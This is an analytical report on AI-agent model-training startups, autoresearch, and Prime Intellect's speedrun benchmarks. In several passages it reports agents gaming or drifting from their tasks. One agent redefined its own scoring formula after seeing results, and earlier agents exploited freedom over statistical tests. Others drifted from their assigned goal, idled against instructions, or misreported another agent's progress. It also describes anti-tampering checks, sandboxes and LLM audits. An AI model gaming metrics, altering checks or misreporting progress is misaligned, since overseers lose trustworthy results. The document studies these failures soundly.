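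METR (2026), a group that measures what AI agents can do, proposes a way to make the missing comparison between people and agents. It estimates how much improvement each achieves for a given budget, counting labour, tokens and experiments, and finds the budget at which the two curves cross. Below this "expenditure horizon", agents achieve more than people for the same budget, and above it they achieve less. METR illustrates the method with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model faster, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

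An invented agent shows how the calculation works. Suppose people keep getting 1% for every $2,500, while the agent's improvement, in percent, is 0.08 times the square root of the dollars spent. With $10,000, the agent gets 8% and people get 4%. With $90,000, the agent gets 24% and people get 36%. The curves cross where

0.08√*b* = *b*/2,500, so √*b* = 200 and *b* = $40,000.

A company that tested this agent only with a $10,000 budget would conclude that it was twice as good as people. Mirendil's project tested agents at a single, much larger budget and on a different task, and it provides no human results for comparison.

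Mirendil could afford to repeat the whole project. Four more pretraining projects, two with agents and two without, would use up to $40 million of computing, or 4% of the money it raised in November. A cheaper design would divide pretraining into smaller jobs, such as filtering a dataset or choosing a learning rate schedule. The company could randomly assign each job to researchers with or without agents, then compare the hours and the results. A company that starts several ambitious projects will naturally publicise the one that worked. Announcing forty small jobs in advance would address this selection problem by obliging the company to report the failures too.

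### Fern and Lor

Mirendil gave the base model further training to produce Fern, a model for coding and research. Mirendil writes that Fern holds up to 10 million tokens of context, enough for days of an agent's work. This is useful for finding out why a long training run failed, since the model can take in several days of logs along with the code. Such a long context is technically difficult because a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, compares each token with every earlier one. Ten times as many tokens therefore means about a hundred times as many comparisons. Developers of models with very long contexts usually look for a method that needs less computation.

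A model that can take in 10 million tokens may still miss the important ones. The simplest test is to hide one fact in a huge file and ask the model for it. Diagnosing a failed run is harder because the cause could be a setting that someone changed two days before it did any harm. The model then has to connect two lines that are millions of tokens apart, neither of which looks suspicious by itself.

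Fern came after Mirendil-Base, so the agents that built Mirendil-Base must have run on some other model. If that model came from a large laboratory, much of the agents' skill did too, and another startup could have rented the same model. Somebody could test what Mirendil has added by giving the same training problems to agents running on Fern and on the earlier model.

Mirendil sells this way of working through its platform, Lor, which it also uses internally. Lor coordinates hundreds of agents that write code and run experiments for days. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Lor also works with other developers' models, that researchers can follow and stop individual agents, and that the invitation-only test version is free. Among the four degrees of automation, Lor counts as a system of directed agents because the customer sets the goal and chooses between lines of research.

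With hundreds of agents, a researcher can review only a sample of their decisions. Suppose 200 agents work for three days, and each makes one decision an hour that is worth reviewing. At two minutes each, a person would need 480 hours to review all 14,400 decisions. The researcher has to rely on the final score and on summaries, which the agents themselves may have written. This is probably enough to catch errors that lower the score, but it won't catch the leaked test code in the tutorials, because that error raises the score.

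Behnam Neyshabur, Mirendil's chief executive, calls the company's plan "AI for AI for science", according to The Next Web (2026). Mirendil's agents would design experiments, search for settings, evaluate models and start the next round of training, so that a university biology lab could build its own model without a machine-learning team. One of his examples is a model that predicts a person's risk of Alzheimer's disease. Mirendil claims its agents would cut months of work to days. That may be realistic for training, but checking the predictions requires knowing who later developed the disease. If a hospital already has decades of records, the agents can start at once. Otherwise, researchers have to wait for the patients to age, so faster training makes little difference.

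The contract company has less reason to be interested, because it could fine-tune an open-weight model for a tiny fraction of $10 million. Pretraining from scratch makes more sense for data unlike ordinary text, such as protein measurements or factory robot readings, where existing language models are less useful starting points.

### A hundred attempts at the same problem

Autoscience, a startup in San Mateo, California, offers a managed service rather than a single large demonstration. Autoscience (2026) describes automated scientists that devise and test new methods, and automated engineers that add the successful ones to a customer's model. Its customers are large firms that already train specialised models. It is targeting finance, manufacturing and fraud detection first.

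Autoscience has two products, according to R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*. Carl generates hypotheses and writes papers, and Mira, the commercial product, builds research ideas into customers' working models. Eliot Cowan, the chief executive, argues that once a machine can do research, ideas become plentiful and the hard part is implementing them. He says that some companies take more than a year to adopt new research and that the delay can cost them six or seven figures.

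Cowan also says that Autoscience has found it very useful to have 100 systems work independently on the same goal and keep the best result. How well this works depends on the precision of the test. If the 100 resulting models differ in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 points. The best of 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 5.6 points, above the mean. Only a fifth of the variance in the scores comes from real differences, so the winner's true advantage is about 1.1 points. If a larger test cuts the random error to 0.5 points, the winner appears to be 2.8 points better than average and is really about 2.2 points better.

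A bank testing a fraud-detection model may have ten million transactions on file but only a few thousand known frauds, and the number of frauds limits how precisely it can measure the share of frauds the model catches. If the model catches 80% of 2,000 frauds, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points.

Autoscience cites two public results. One is a paper by its system that a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025. The company says its system was the first AI system to produce a peer-reviewed research paper. As with The AI Scientist's workshop paper, acceptance means that reviewers found the work respectable, not that the idea would improve a bank's model.

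The second result is a silver medal in Santa 2025, a contest with 3,300 teams on the website Kaggle. This is stronger evidence because Kaggle scored the entries. In contests of that size, silver goes to teams in roughly the top 5% that miss gold, so Autoscience's system finished in about the top 165. However, the task was ideal for a system that makes many attempts and keeps the best. Entrants had to pack Christmas-tree shapes into the smallest possible squares, and a computer can measure a packing exactly and try millions of arrangements with little computation. Training a fraud model is slower, and the scores are noisy. Readers can look up the paper and the contest results, but only the customer and Autoscience can see an improvement to a customer's private model.

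### Counting improvement loops

Discovery Loop, which announced a $1.2 billion seed round on 2 December 2026, cites more than 5,000 automated improvement loops as its evidence. If each is one pass through the research loop, the count measures activity and doesn't show how much progress the loops produced.

Suppose 1% of 5,000 loops produce a change worth keeping, each change improves efficiency by 0.1%, and the gains multiply. The total improvement is 1.001⁵⁰, or about 5%. If 10% of the loops succeed and each gain is 0.5%, the total is 1.005⁵⁰⁰, or about a twelvefold improvement. Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, with its 2% gain from about 10,000 runs, is a real case near the lower end.

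Some of the changes that a loop keeps will be worthless. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, 5,000 useless proposals will produce about 250 apparent improvements. A developer can remove most of these by testing each one again on fresh data, since only about 12 or 13 would pass twice. To judge the system, a reader therefore needs to know how many changes passed a second test and how much they improved the model when used together. The reader also needs to know the size of the experiments, because 5,000 loops on one machine would take about three and a half days if the model trains in a minute, but almost 14 years if it trains in a day.

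### The money and the reasons for it

These startups raised most of their money in the second half of 2026.

| Date | Company | Round | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2026 | Autoscience | Seed | $14 million |
| 24 June 2026 | Mirendil | Seed | $200 million |
| 12 November 2026 | Mirendil | Series A | $1 billion |
| 2 December 2026 | Discovery Loop | Seed | $1.2 billion |

Mirendil's first investors backed the company for its people, as Mirendil-Base did not appear until October. Neyshabur and his co-founder, Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic in December 2025, and by March they were discussing a $175 million round at a $1 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. The June round raised $200 million at the same valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research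 with AI* (2026). The November round valued the company at $5 billion, according to people who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. If both valuations include the new money, investors in November valued the existing company at $4 billion, four times its value in June.

The Mirendil-Base results may explain part of that rise, but a funding round is weak evidence that a technology works. Suppose a fund pays $1 billion for a fifth of a company that has a 10% chance of being worth $50 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. The expected value of the stake is 0.1 × 0.2 × $50 billion, or $1 billion. Ignoring later dilution and the years of waiting, the fund breaks even on average, even though the company has a 90% chance of failing. A fund can also reduce its risk by backing several companies. The venture fund S32, for example, invested in both Autoscience and Mirendil.

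Some of Mirendil's investors also sell the computing it needs. Google joined the November round, and Nvidia invested earlier in the year. Mirendil has a multi-year agreement to use Google Cloud's own chips along with Nvidia equipment. Part of the money will therefore probably return to Google and Nvidia as revenue, which gives them a reason to invest that a pension fund wouldn't have.

In *Investing in Mirendil*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that invested in the company, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) explain that training large general-purpose models costs tens of billions of dollars and takes hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which has concentrated researchers and money in a few big laboratories. They expect those laboratories to keep developing the general abilities of AI, and see room for other companies beside them. The laboratories' terms of service also give an independent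 supplier an opening, because they generally forbid customers to use the laboratories' models to develop competing ones. A customer who runs Lor on one of those models presumably still has to obey that laboratory's terms.

Kleiner Perkins also argues that Mirendil's product should improve as the company uses it. It describes most AI laboratories as research organisations that happen to use AI, and Mirendil as a laboratory built around AI from the start. Mirendil trains models that are good at AI research and then uses them in its own research, so each model should help produce a better one if the approach works.

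The feedback argument applies at least as well to the large laboratories, which are also automating their research and have far more computing power to run the experiments their agents propose. Bornstein and Aubakirova themselves write that the laboratories' advantage compounds as the frontier moves. Mirendil could still do well by selling tools that the laboratories prefer to keep for themselves, or by serving fields too small to interest them, neither of which requires its own models to improve faster than anyone else's.

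The scarcity argument also has a gap. Mirendil wants to put this kind of research "within reach of every scientist and engineer", but in its demonstration the researcher still chose the ideas and judged the results, the tasks where training experience matters most. The agents replaced the people who write code and watch training runs, who are easier to find. A better demonstration would give Lor to a biologist who has never trained a model, with a fixed budget and a test that someone else wrote.

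## Open projects that publish their code and experiment logs

The best-known open project in automated training is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released in March 2026. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks the score, and keeps or undoes the edit. It can run about twelve experiments an hour on one GPU, or roughly 100 overnight, and records them in a table.

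### How autoresearch works

*prepare.py* downloads the data, trains the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and calculates the score. The agent isn't allowed to change this file, because it could then improve the score by testing the model on easier text or altering the formula. Karpathy's notes mark the file "do not modify", but this works only if the agent follows the instruction.

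The agent may edit only *train.py*, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It can change anything in that file, including the model's design. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, puts the code at 630 lines. Limiting the agent to one file keeps each edit short enough for a person to review.

In a third file, *program.md*, a person tells the agent what to try and what to leave alone. Karpathy expects users to improve these instructions over time. Agents can still drift from their task. *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating*, from the chip company Cerebras, describes an agent that was left overnight to reduce memory use and instead spent twelve hours studying how few weights a model needs.

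Every training run lasts five minutes, not counting start-up. Without a limit, the agent could lower the loss just by training for longer. The limit also puts bigger models at a disadvantage, because they complete fewer training steps in the same time. But a faster chip completes more steps, so people with different hardware can't compare their scores. A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site, warned that a change might help in the first five minutes and hold the model back later. A high learning rate, for example, can lower the loss quickly and then stall.

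The score is the number of bits per byte of held-out text. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which compares teams of agents on the same task, gives the calculation. It adds up the loss on every token, divides by the length of the text in bytes, and converts the result to bits:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

A byte is about one letter of English. If a model gives a probability of 1/16 to each four-byte token, its loss per token is ln 16, or 2.77, and its score is 2.77/(0.693 × 4), or 1. Lower scores are better, and Autoresearch's unmodified code scores close to 1. Counting bytes rather than tokens keeps comparisons fair between models with different tokenizers. Using a single score also stops the agent from picking whichever measure improved after an experiment.

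If an edit beats the best score so far, the agent keeps it and builds the next experiment on it. If not, the agent restores the previous version, so harmful changes don't pile up. However, the agent can miss changes that only help together, as can a team that tunes data and settings separately.

### The two-day run

Karpathy let an agent work for two days. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Blockchain News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training*, which relays Karpathy's own post, reports that the agent worked on a 12-layer model and that the larger model, with 24 layers, went from 2.02 hours of training to 1.80. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a page of Karpathy's larger training project, defines this as the time an eight-GPU machine needs to train a model that outscores OpenAI's 2019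 model GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests.

Most of the changes Karpathy listed were repairs and adjustments. The agent sharpened the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens matter, and let some layers use tokens from further back. It corrected two optimizer settings and added regularization, which discourages extreme weights, to one part of the model. It also tuned the starting weights and the schedule for weight decay, which shrinks weights during training.

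The result on the larger model is good evidence that the changes work, since the agent hadn't been optimizing for that model. Edits that suited only the small model, or only that piece of held-out text, would probably not have made the larger one train faster. However, Karpathy reported the result for all 20 changes together, so a few of them might account for the whole 11%.

In a second round, the time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that he had told the agent to look for ideas in the nanoGPT speedrun's code, and that it came back with new model components as well as more tuning. The components needed new code, which an ordinary search over settings couldn't have written. But people had already put many good ideas into the speedrun's code, so the result is better evidence that agents can find and adapt ideas than that they can invent them.

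### Larger runs and ordinary tuning

Other groups soon repeated the experiment. Red Hat (2026), a business software company, had an AI agent run 198 experiments on its own platform without human intervention. The agent kept 29 changes and lowered the validation loss by 2.3%.

*Scaling Autoresearch* describes a bigger run by SkyPilot, which makes open-source software for launching computing jobs. SkyPilot gave an agent 16 GPUs. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results, and the score improved from 1.003 to 0.974. For a four-byte token, that raises the typical probability of the right answer from about 6.2% to 6.7%. The run cost less than $300. With many GPUs, the agent could test a dozen combinations at once, so it was less likely to miss changes that only help together. The run was faster than it would have been on one GPU but used more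 GPU time in total. It took 128 GPU-hours, while SkyPilot estimates that one GPU would have needed 72 hours to reach the same score.

Most of the improvement came early, from adjusting simple settings. The first 200 or so experiments, which changed settings such as the batch size (how much text the model reads per step), lowered the score by 0.022. Widening the model lowered it by another 0.004, and everything after that by 0.003. Three of the 16 GPUs were a faster type, and the same settings scored about 0.005 better on them. SkyPilot reports that at least one of the later scores came from these GPUs. If the earlier score of 0.977 came from a slower GPU, the hardware alone could explain the last 0.003, without any better training recipe.

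Kahn reports that some critics saw autoresearch as mostly a rediscovery of part of AutoML. Karpathy replied that older methods were far weaker than a language model, which can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments. He has conceded that, without specific instructions, the agent seems to default to something like ordinary tuning.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM agents with classical search programs on Karpathy's training code. The researchers set a range for each of 14 settings in the code, and the classical programs chose values within those ranges. Agents either chose from the same ranges or edited the code freely. Every method had 24 hours of GPU time, and the researchers ran each one three times.

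| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Unmodified code | 0.991 |
| Agent choosing settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical method | 0.9768 |
| Centaur, a combination, with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

TPE learns which settings the good runs have in common and tries similar ones. It beat the agents that used Qwen, an open-weight model, and effectively tied with the one that used Opus 4.6. The gap between those two was 0.0002, about a tenth of its standard error. Agents that chose from the fixed ranges did badly. Some of the language-model methods kept proposing models too big for the GPU's memory, about as often as random guessing did, even though they had information on which earlier attempts had crashed.

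Centaur, the method that did best, combines a classical program called CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes settings, and on 30% of the trials the language model receives its internal calculations and can replace the proposal. Centaur's result suggests that the two approaches have different strengths, although three runs per method are too few to be sure of the size of its lead.

Ferreira and colleagues used agents from early 2026, and newer ones might beat the classical search programs. Those programs also had help from people, who chose the range for each setting. Still, the programs are free, with no token charges. A vendor of automated training should therefore show that its agents beat a classical search given the same GPU time, but AutoScientist's launch test compared it only with settings chosen by people.

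### An agent that redesigns the data

Autoresearch keeps the training data fixed, but in an experiment Hugging Face published in August 2026, the agent could change only the data. The model being trained has about 2 billion parameters and answers questions about images. Its data came mainly from FineVision, a pool of 24 million examples from 185 sources. Five Hugging Face researchers had spent months and more than 200,000 GPU-hours building the pool and improving its mixture. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, was limited to 11,000 GPU-hours.

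The agent decided how much data to take from each source, which examples to filter out or repeat, and how to order them. It could also import outside datasets or use another model to write new questions about images. Each training run took about 38 hours on eight GPUs. A small program started a new session whenever a job finished, so the agent didn't have to wait during the run. The agent then read the logbook from earlier sessions, studied the new scores, planned another run and updated the logbook.

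Over 64 of these iterations, the agent trained 19 models, and seven runs failed. The fifth model had the highest simple average across ten benchmarks, at 62.8% compared with the baseline's 58.8%, and it improved on the baseline in all ten.

This result is impressive, but the agent's 11,000 hours built on the researchers' 200,000. The agent started with the pool they had created and could read what they had learned from it. A fairer comparison would give a fresh team of researchers the same pool, the same 11,000 hours and a few weeks.

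Hugging Face took more precautions against tampering than Karpathy had. It made the 39 files containing the training and scoring code read-only and compared their digital fingerprints with those of the originals before each launch. The fingerprints were the more useful protection because the agent could have restored its own permission to edit. Any mismatch stopped the loop until a person had reviewed it.

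The team deliberately left open how to combine the benchmark results into an overall score. The agent invented its own formula and changed it several times. Under the final formula, the best model was the 11th rather than the fifth. The 11th model's mixture repeated scarce data, put long answers before short ones, and dropped the third of each image source whose text matched the images worst. The agent had a sensible reason for at least some of the changes. It had found that on several benchmarks, a single model's score varied about as much between late checkpoints as scores varied across seven different mixtures, so it averaged the last few checkpoints. But an agent that can change the formula after seeing the results can also, without intending to cheat, settle on one that makes its preferred run look better. Fixing the formula in advance would have avoided this.

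Access to the scoring code was also useful. For three days, the agent couldn't understand why its models did badly on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. It then found that the grader accepted "B. Explanation" but rejected the same answer if a blank line followed the letter. After the team fixed this, the fifth model's score rose from 64.6% to 77.6% and the baseline's from 69.2% to 76.0%, so the model that had looked worse was slightly better. A vendor's customer who sees only a final score could not have found this bug.

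The work has two main weaknesses. Hugging Face trained only one model for each mixture, so nobody knows how much the scores would change if it trained the same mixture again. It also used the same ten benchmarks to guide the search and to report the result, and the agent read the test questions. After finding that 83.5% of the perception questions in one benchmark were about recognising names, places, artworks or text, the agent wrote a recipe that cut a source for ordinary object recognition from 7.9% of the mixture to 0.85%. That change may improve the score while making the model worse at recognising ordinary objects for users who need that.

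### How chance picks a winner

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to a training script and none has any effect. The scores will still differ, because training usually starts from random weights and takes examples in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the best of the 100 will look about 2.5σ better than average, as with Autoscience's 100 systems, but here the whole advantage is luck. A single score has about a 1% chance of being at least 2.3σ better than average, so we would expect about one such score in 100 attempts. The advantage grows slowly, from about 1.5σ with 10 attempts to 3.2σ with 1,000.

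In a Hacker News thread posted by simonpure, a reader pointed out that the last improvement in a plot of autoresearch's results came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard tried up to 10,000 seeds on an image recognition task and found it surprisingly easy to get one that did much better than average.

The keep-or-revert rule turns this kind of luck into a list of improvements. If no change has any effect, the second score has a 1/2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1/3 chance of being the best so far, and so on. After the original code and 100 useless changes, the expected number of kept changes is

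1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2.

In *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch*, Sharon reports having six "improvements" after 700 experiments and no confidence in any of them. They may have been real, but one would expect the agent to keep about six changes even if all 700 were useless.

The number of changes an agent keeps is a poor guide to how many of them work. Karpathy's agent kept 20 changes out of 700, and Red Hat's kept 29 out of 198, which is too many for chance alone, since chance would give about six and five. But after even a few real improvements, an agent can keep many more useless changes. A large improvement can set a new record without a lucky score, and the following changes then have a good chance of beating it by luck. If five large improvements were spread evenly among 700 experiments and the other changes did nothing, the agent would also keep about 26 useless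 changes. The true number is probably lower because many changes do harm.

BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* describes a larger effort in which one agent ran 100 experiments just to measure the effect of the seed. Many of the claimed improvements were no bigger than that effect.

The remedy is to retrain the promising versions with new seeds. Suppose σ is 0.001 bits per byte and the best of 100 changes looks 0.0025 better than the original code. The agent retrains both versions eight times. The standard deviation of each average is 0.001/√8, or about 0.00035, and that of the difference between them is 0.0005. If the change is useless, the new difference will usually be within 0.001 of zero. If the change improves the score by 0.002, the improvement will be obvious. The agent has to leave the first score out of the new average,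 because averaging it with four new scores would keep a fifth of the error due to luck, or 0.0005.

Retesting the five best changes and the original code eight times each takes 48 runs, or four hours of autoresearch. Testing all 100 changes eight times would take almost three days.

New seeds don't fix a test that the agent has used too often. After hundreds of experiments scored on the same held-out text, the agent may have found settings that happen to suit that text, and they will keep doing well on it whatever the seed. A fresh test set exposes this, but it can't show whether the recipe is reliable. The model trained with seed 137 may really be a little better than the one trained with seed 42, which is useful to a company that wants that particular model, but a researcher gains nothing by using the same seed to train a larger one.

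Researchers can also repeat the whole search. *AlphaLab* (2026), which describes a system of several agents, ran its main search five times with the same starting information, and all five searches matched or beat a simple keep-or-revert loop. Ferreira and colleagues' results show why repetition matters. Their three CMA-ES searches ranged from 0.9741 at best to 0.9829 at worst. CMA-ES did worse than TPE on average, but a single lucky search would have made it look better.

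A rough calculation suggests that luck isn't the main explanation for the 6.8% gain reported in Hugging Face's experiment. The best of 19 useless changes looks about 1.8 standard deviations (σ) better on average. In its notes, the agent treated differences of about 0.8% as noise. If σ were that size, the best of 19 equally good mixtures would look about 1.5% better than the baseline. For luck to produce a 6.8% gain, σ would have to be about 3.7%. Ruling that out would require training the same mixture more than once, because variation within a run may understate variation between runs.

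Training the winner and the baseline five times each would take about 3,000 GPU-hours, a little over a quarter of the agent's budget. Testing the two existing models on image benchmarks that the agent never saw would take much less compute because it requires no training.

### Open projects beside commercial products

| | autoresearch | Hugging Face's experiment | AutoScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
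| Code | Public | Public | Private |
| Record of experiments | Every attempt, if the user publishes it | A report covering all 19 models | Final settings and scores, if the user publishes them |
| Objective | One fixed score, which users can replace | Ten benchmarks, combined by the agent | Usually win rate against the starting model |
| Size of model | About 50 million parameters | About 2 billion | Up to at least 109 billion, with LoRA |
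| Who pays for computing | The user | Hugging Face | Adaption, during the trial |

The open experiments are much smaller than commercial ones, which limits what they can prove about commercial products. Karpathy expects every frontier laboratory to use agents this way, with ideas moving from small models to larger ones, but acknowledges that this is much more complex at scale. Hugging Face warns that its agent's findings may not apply to larger training budgets, because the best mixture depends on model size and the amount of training. But companies that work at larger scale publish less, so the open experiments are often the best evidence available.

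Open code lets users choose the objective. The contract company could replace bits per byte with the number of risky clauses missed, whereas a commercial tool may offer only a win rate. But the company would need an engineer to write the scoring program and make sure the agent couldn't exploit it, and it was hoping to avoid hiring one.

Even when a project publishes everything, outsiders may not check it. At the $2 per GPU-hour that SkyPilot quotes, a night of autoresearch costs less than $20, so plenty of people can repeat it. A single training run from Hugging Face's experiment would cost about $600, which outsiders are less likely to spend on somebody else's result. They can still find mistakes by reading the published material, as the reader who spotted the seed change did.

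Outsiders can't always check results produced with open code. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, ran Karpathy's autoresearch overnight on company data and announced a 19% gain after 37 experiments. The code is public, but without Shopify's data and test, outsiders can't tell what improved by 19%.

The division between open and commercial is also blurry because companies did much of the open work. Hugging Face is a company, and SkyPilot and Red Hat both used autoresearch to demonstrate their own software. They had an incentive to show a successful run, just as Adaption did. Unlike Adaption, SkyPilot published its set-up and enough detail about its GPUs for readers to question its last few gains.

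Many open projects also rely on closed models for research. Hugging Face used Opus 5 through a $100 subscription, and SkyPilot used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If Anthropic changes or withdraws a model, researchers can no longer repeat the search exactly, but they can still train on the mixture it found. Open-weight agents would avoid this dependence. The Qwen agent in Ferreira and colleagues' test did worse than Opus 4.6, but Hugging Face cites a speedrun test in which Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, performed nearly as well as Opus 5.

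This dependence also affects who can stop misuse. Karpathy released autoresearch under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code and disclaims the author's liability. He can't see who runs it or take it back. If someone uses it to train a harmful model, the company that supplies the agent may notice and close the account, but no supplier monitors an open-weight agent running on a private machine. Adaption can refuse a customer or inspect a suspicious dataset before training starts, but it loses that control once the customer downloads the weights.

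## Benchmarks of AI agents as model trainers

Karpathy's and Hugging Face's experiments each followed one agent working on one problem. A benchmark gives many agents the same problem, budget and scoring rule, so readers can compare the agents with each other and, less easily, with people. Researchers have tested two main jobs this way. In the nanoGPT speedrun, an agent tries to pretrain a small model more efficiently. In PostTrainBench, it tries to improve a pretrained model's performance on a particular test.

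### How the speedrun works

Keller Jordan's original nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.8% (*e*^−3.28 ≈ 0.038).

The contest's optimizer track, which Prime Intellect used for both of its studies, fixes the model and the data and counts training steps instead of minutes, so a slower method can win. For example, a new optimizer that needs 5% fewer steps sets a record even if each step takes 10% longer, which makes the whole training run 4.5% longer.

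Most entries start from Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun itself. The gradient for a weight matrix is usually much stronger in a few directions than in the others, so an ordinary update mostly follows those few. Muon evens out the strengths, which mathematicians call singular values. It scales them to lie between 0 and 1, then repeatedly applies a polynomial that pushes them towards 1. The baseline in Prime Intellect's August study applies this one 12 times:

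*p*(*x*) = 2*x* − 1.5*x*³ + 0.5*x*⁵

A strength of 0.5 rises to 0.83 after one round and 1.00 after two, while a strength of 0.1 takes five rounds to reach 1.00. Weak directions therefore influence the update about as much as strong ones. An agent can change the polynomial, add a step before or after it, or treat different parts of the network differently, and can soon check whether the loss improved.

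### Agents that could read the human records

In May 2026, Prime Intellect let two agents, OpenAI's Codex (running on GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (running on Claude Opus 4.7), work on the optimizer track for two weeks. They completed about 10,000 runs, which averaged roughly ten minutes each on an eight-GPU machine. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, both below the human record of 2,990.

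The agents could read the contest's past records and the submissions awaiting approval, and their best results drew heavily on both. Claude Code's record-setting recipe combined and tuned several methods that human contestants had recently submitted, including a variant of Muon called Contra-Muon. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only because the agent had stopped working and staff had to restart it, and the new session looked at the latest submissions. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions after starting.

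Prime Intellect also ran one stage of the study in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, to rule out imitation. The agents wrote up many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

The staff intervened about 100 times. Most interventions only checked on progress, but others dealt with broken rules or moved an agent off a method it had become stuck on. In an important early correction, the staff told the agents to keep improving on each new record, because they had treated beating 3,500 steps as the goal. Claude Code also repeatedly concluded that it had run out of things to try. In the first stage it spent about 22 hours idle, waiting for directions, although its written instructions were to carry on. Codex rarely stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

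Both agents often misjudged what they had found. They sometimes rejected a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate for it, and they kept adding components without checking whether the earlier ones still helped. When Claude Code eventually did a thorough round of removing components and retuning the rest, its record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record. A Claude agent that monitored progress was also unreliable, reporting Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex already had a valid one at about 2,950.

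### Agents working offline

For its second study, Prime Intellect cut off the internet. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, describes 153 runs with 18 models. Each agent had an eight-GPU machine, a training script that needed 3,290 steps, and the knowledge that a better method existed. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps. The human record was then 2,600, so the share of the gap that Fable 5 closed was

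(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564/690 = 81.7%.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists every model's best run. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed | Days run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
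| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The 81.7% depends on the step counts used for the starting point and the human record. The human record of 2,600 came from a submission that the contest hadn't yet accepted. The starting count of 3,290 came from Prime Intellect's strict test, but the contest had accepted the same script at 3,250. If the human record would also need 40 more steps to pass the strict test, Fable 5 closed 564 steps of a 650-step gap, or 87%. If somebody lowers the human record to 2,500, those 564 steps would be 71% of the gap. Steps also get harder to save as the total falls. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days.

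The ranking also calls for caution because the models ran for different lengths of time. After 24 hours, Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35 steps, less than the roughly 54 steps that typically separate two runs of the same model at that point. Fable 5's final lead of 194 steps came after it had run three times as long. Prime Intellect does report that Fable 5 and Opus 5 lead the other models on equal budgets of time, experiments or tokens, so it's reasonable to believe that both are better at this task than the rest, but the size of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 5 is much less certain.

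In the May study, GPT-5.5 had access to the public records and occasional human help, and it got down to 2,950 steps. In August, without internet access or human help, it got down only to 3,234. The August run lasted about a day and used a stricter test, so the loss of internet access doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the May result came from what the agent could read.

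### Checks against luck and cheating

To claim a record in the August study, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed seeds. A checking program then accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, rather than 3.28. Prime Intellect estimates that this margin cuts the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. The agent couldn't edit the seeds or the checking program. Prime Intellect added these restrictions because agents in earlier runs had exploited their freedom to choose how many samples went into the statistical test.

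A sandbox limited each agent to its own folder, the data and the programming tools, and a proxy blocked all outside traffic except to the agent's own model. A separate language model audited every run hourly. After hundreds of reports with no cheating or escapes, Prime Intellect stopped the hourly audits and instead checked for cheating when it reviewed progress or exported the logs.

These checks make a false record unlikely, but an agent still has to decide which recipes to test with eight training runs. Prime Intellect's instructions slightly overestimated the random variation in the loss. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation for itself, and those runs cluster near the top of the results. In 42, the agent also found that repeating a training run with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because GPU calculations aren't exactly repeatable. This variation is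 much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on the same seed is more precise.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the choice of seed adds a standard deviation of 0.0012 to the loss and the GPUs add 0.0004. If an agent compares two recipes on different seeds, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of √2 × √(0.0012² + 0.0004²), or about 0.0018. If it uses the same seed for both, and the seed affects both equally, the standard deviation is √2 × 0.0004, or about 0.0006. An agent that used different seeds would need ten times as many runs to be as precise.

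### Familiar ideas, better experiments

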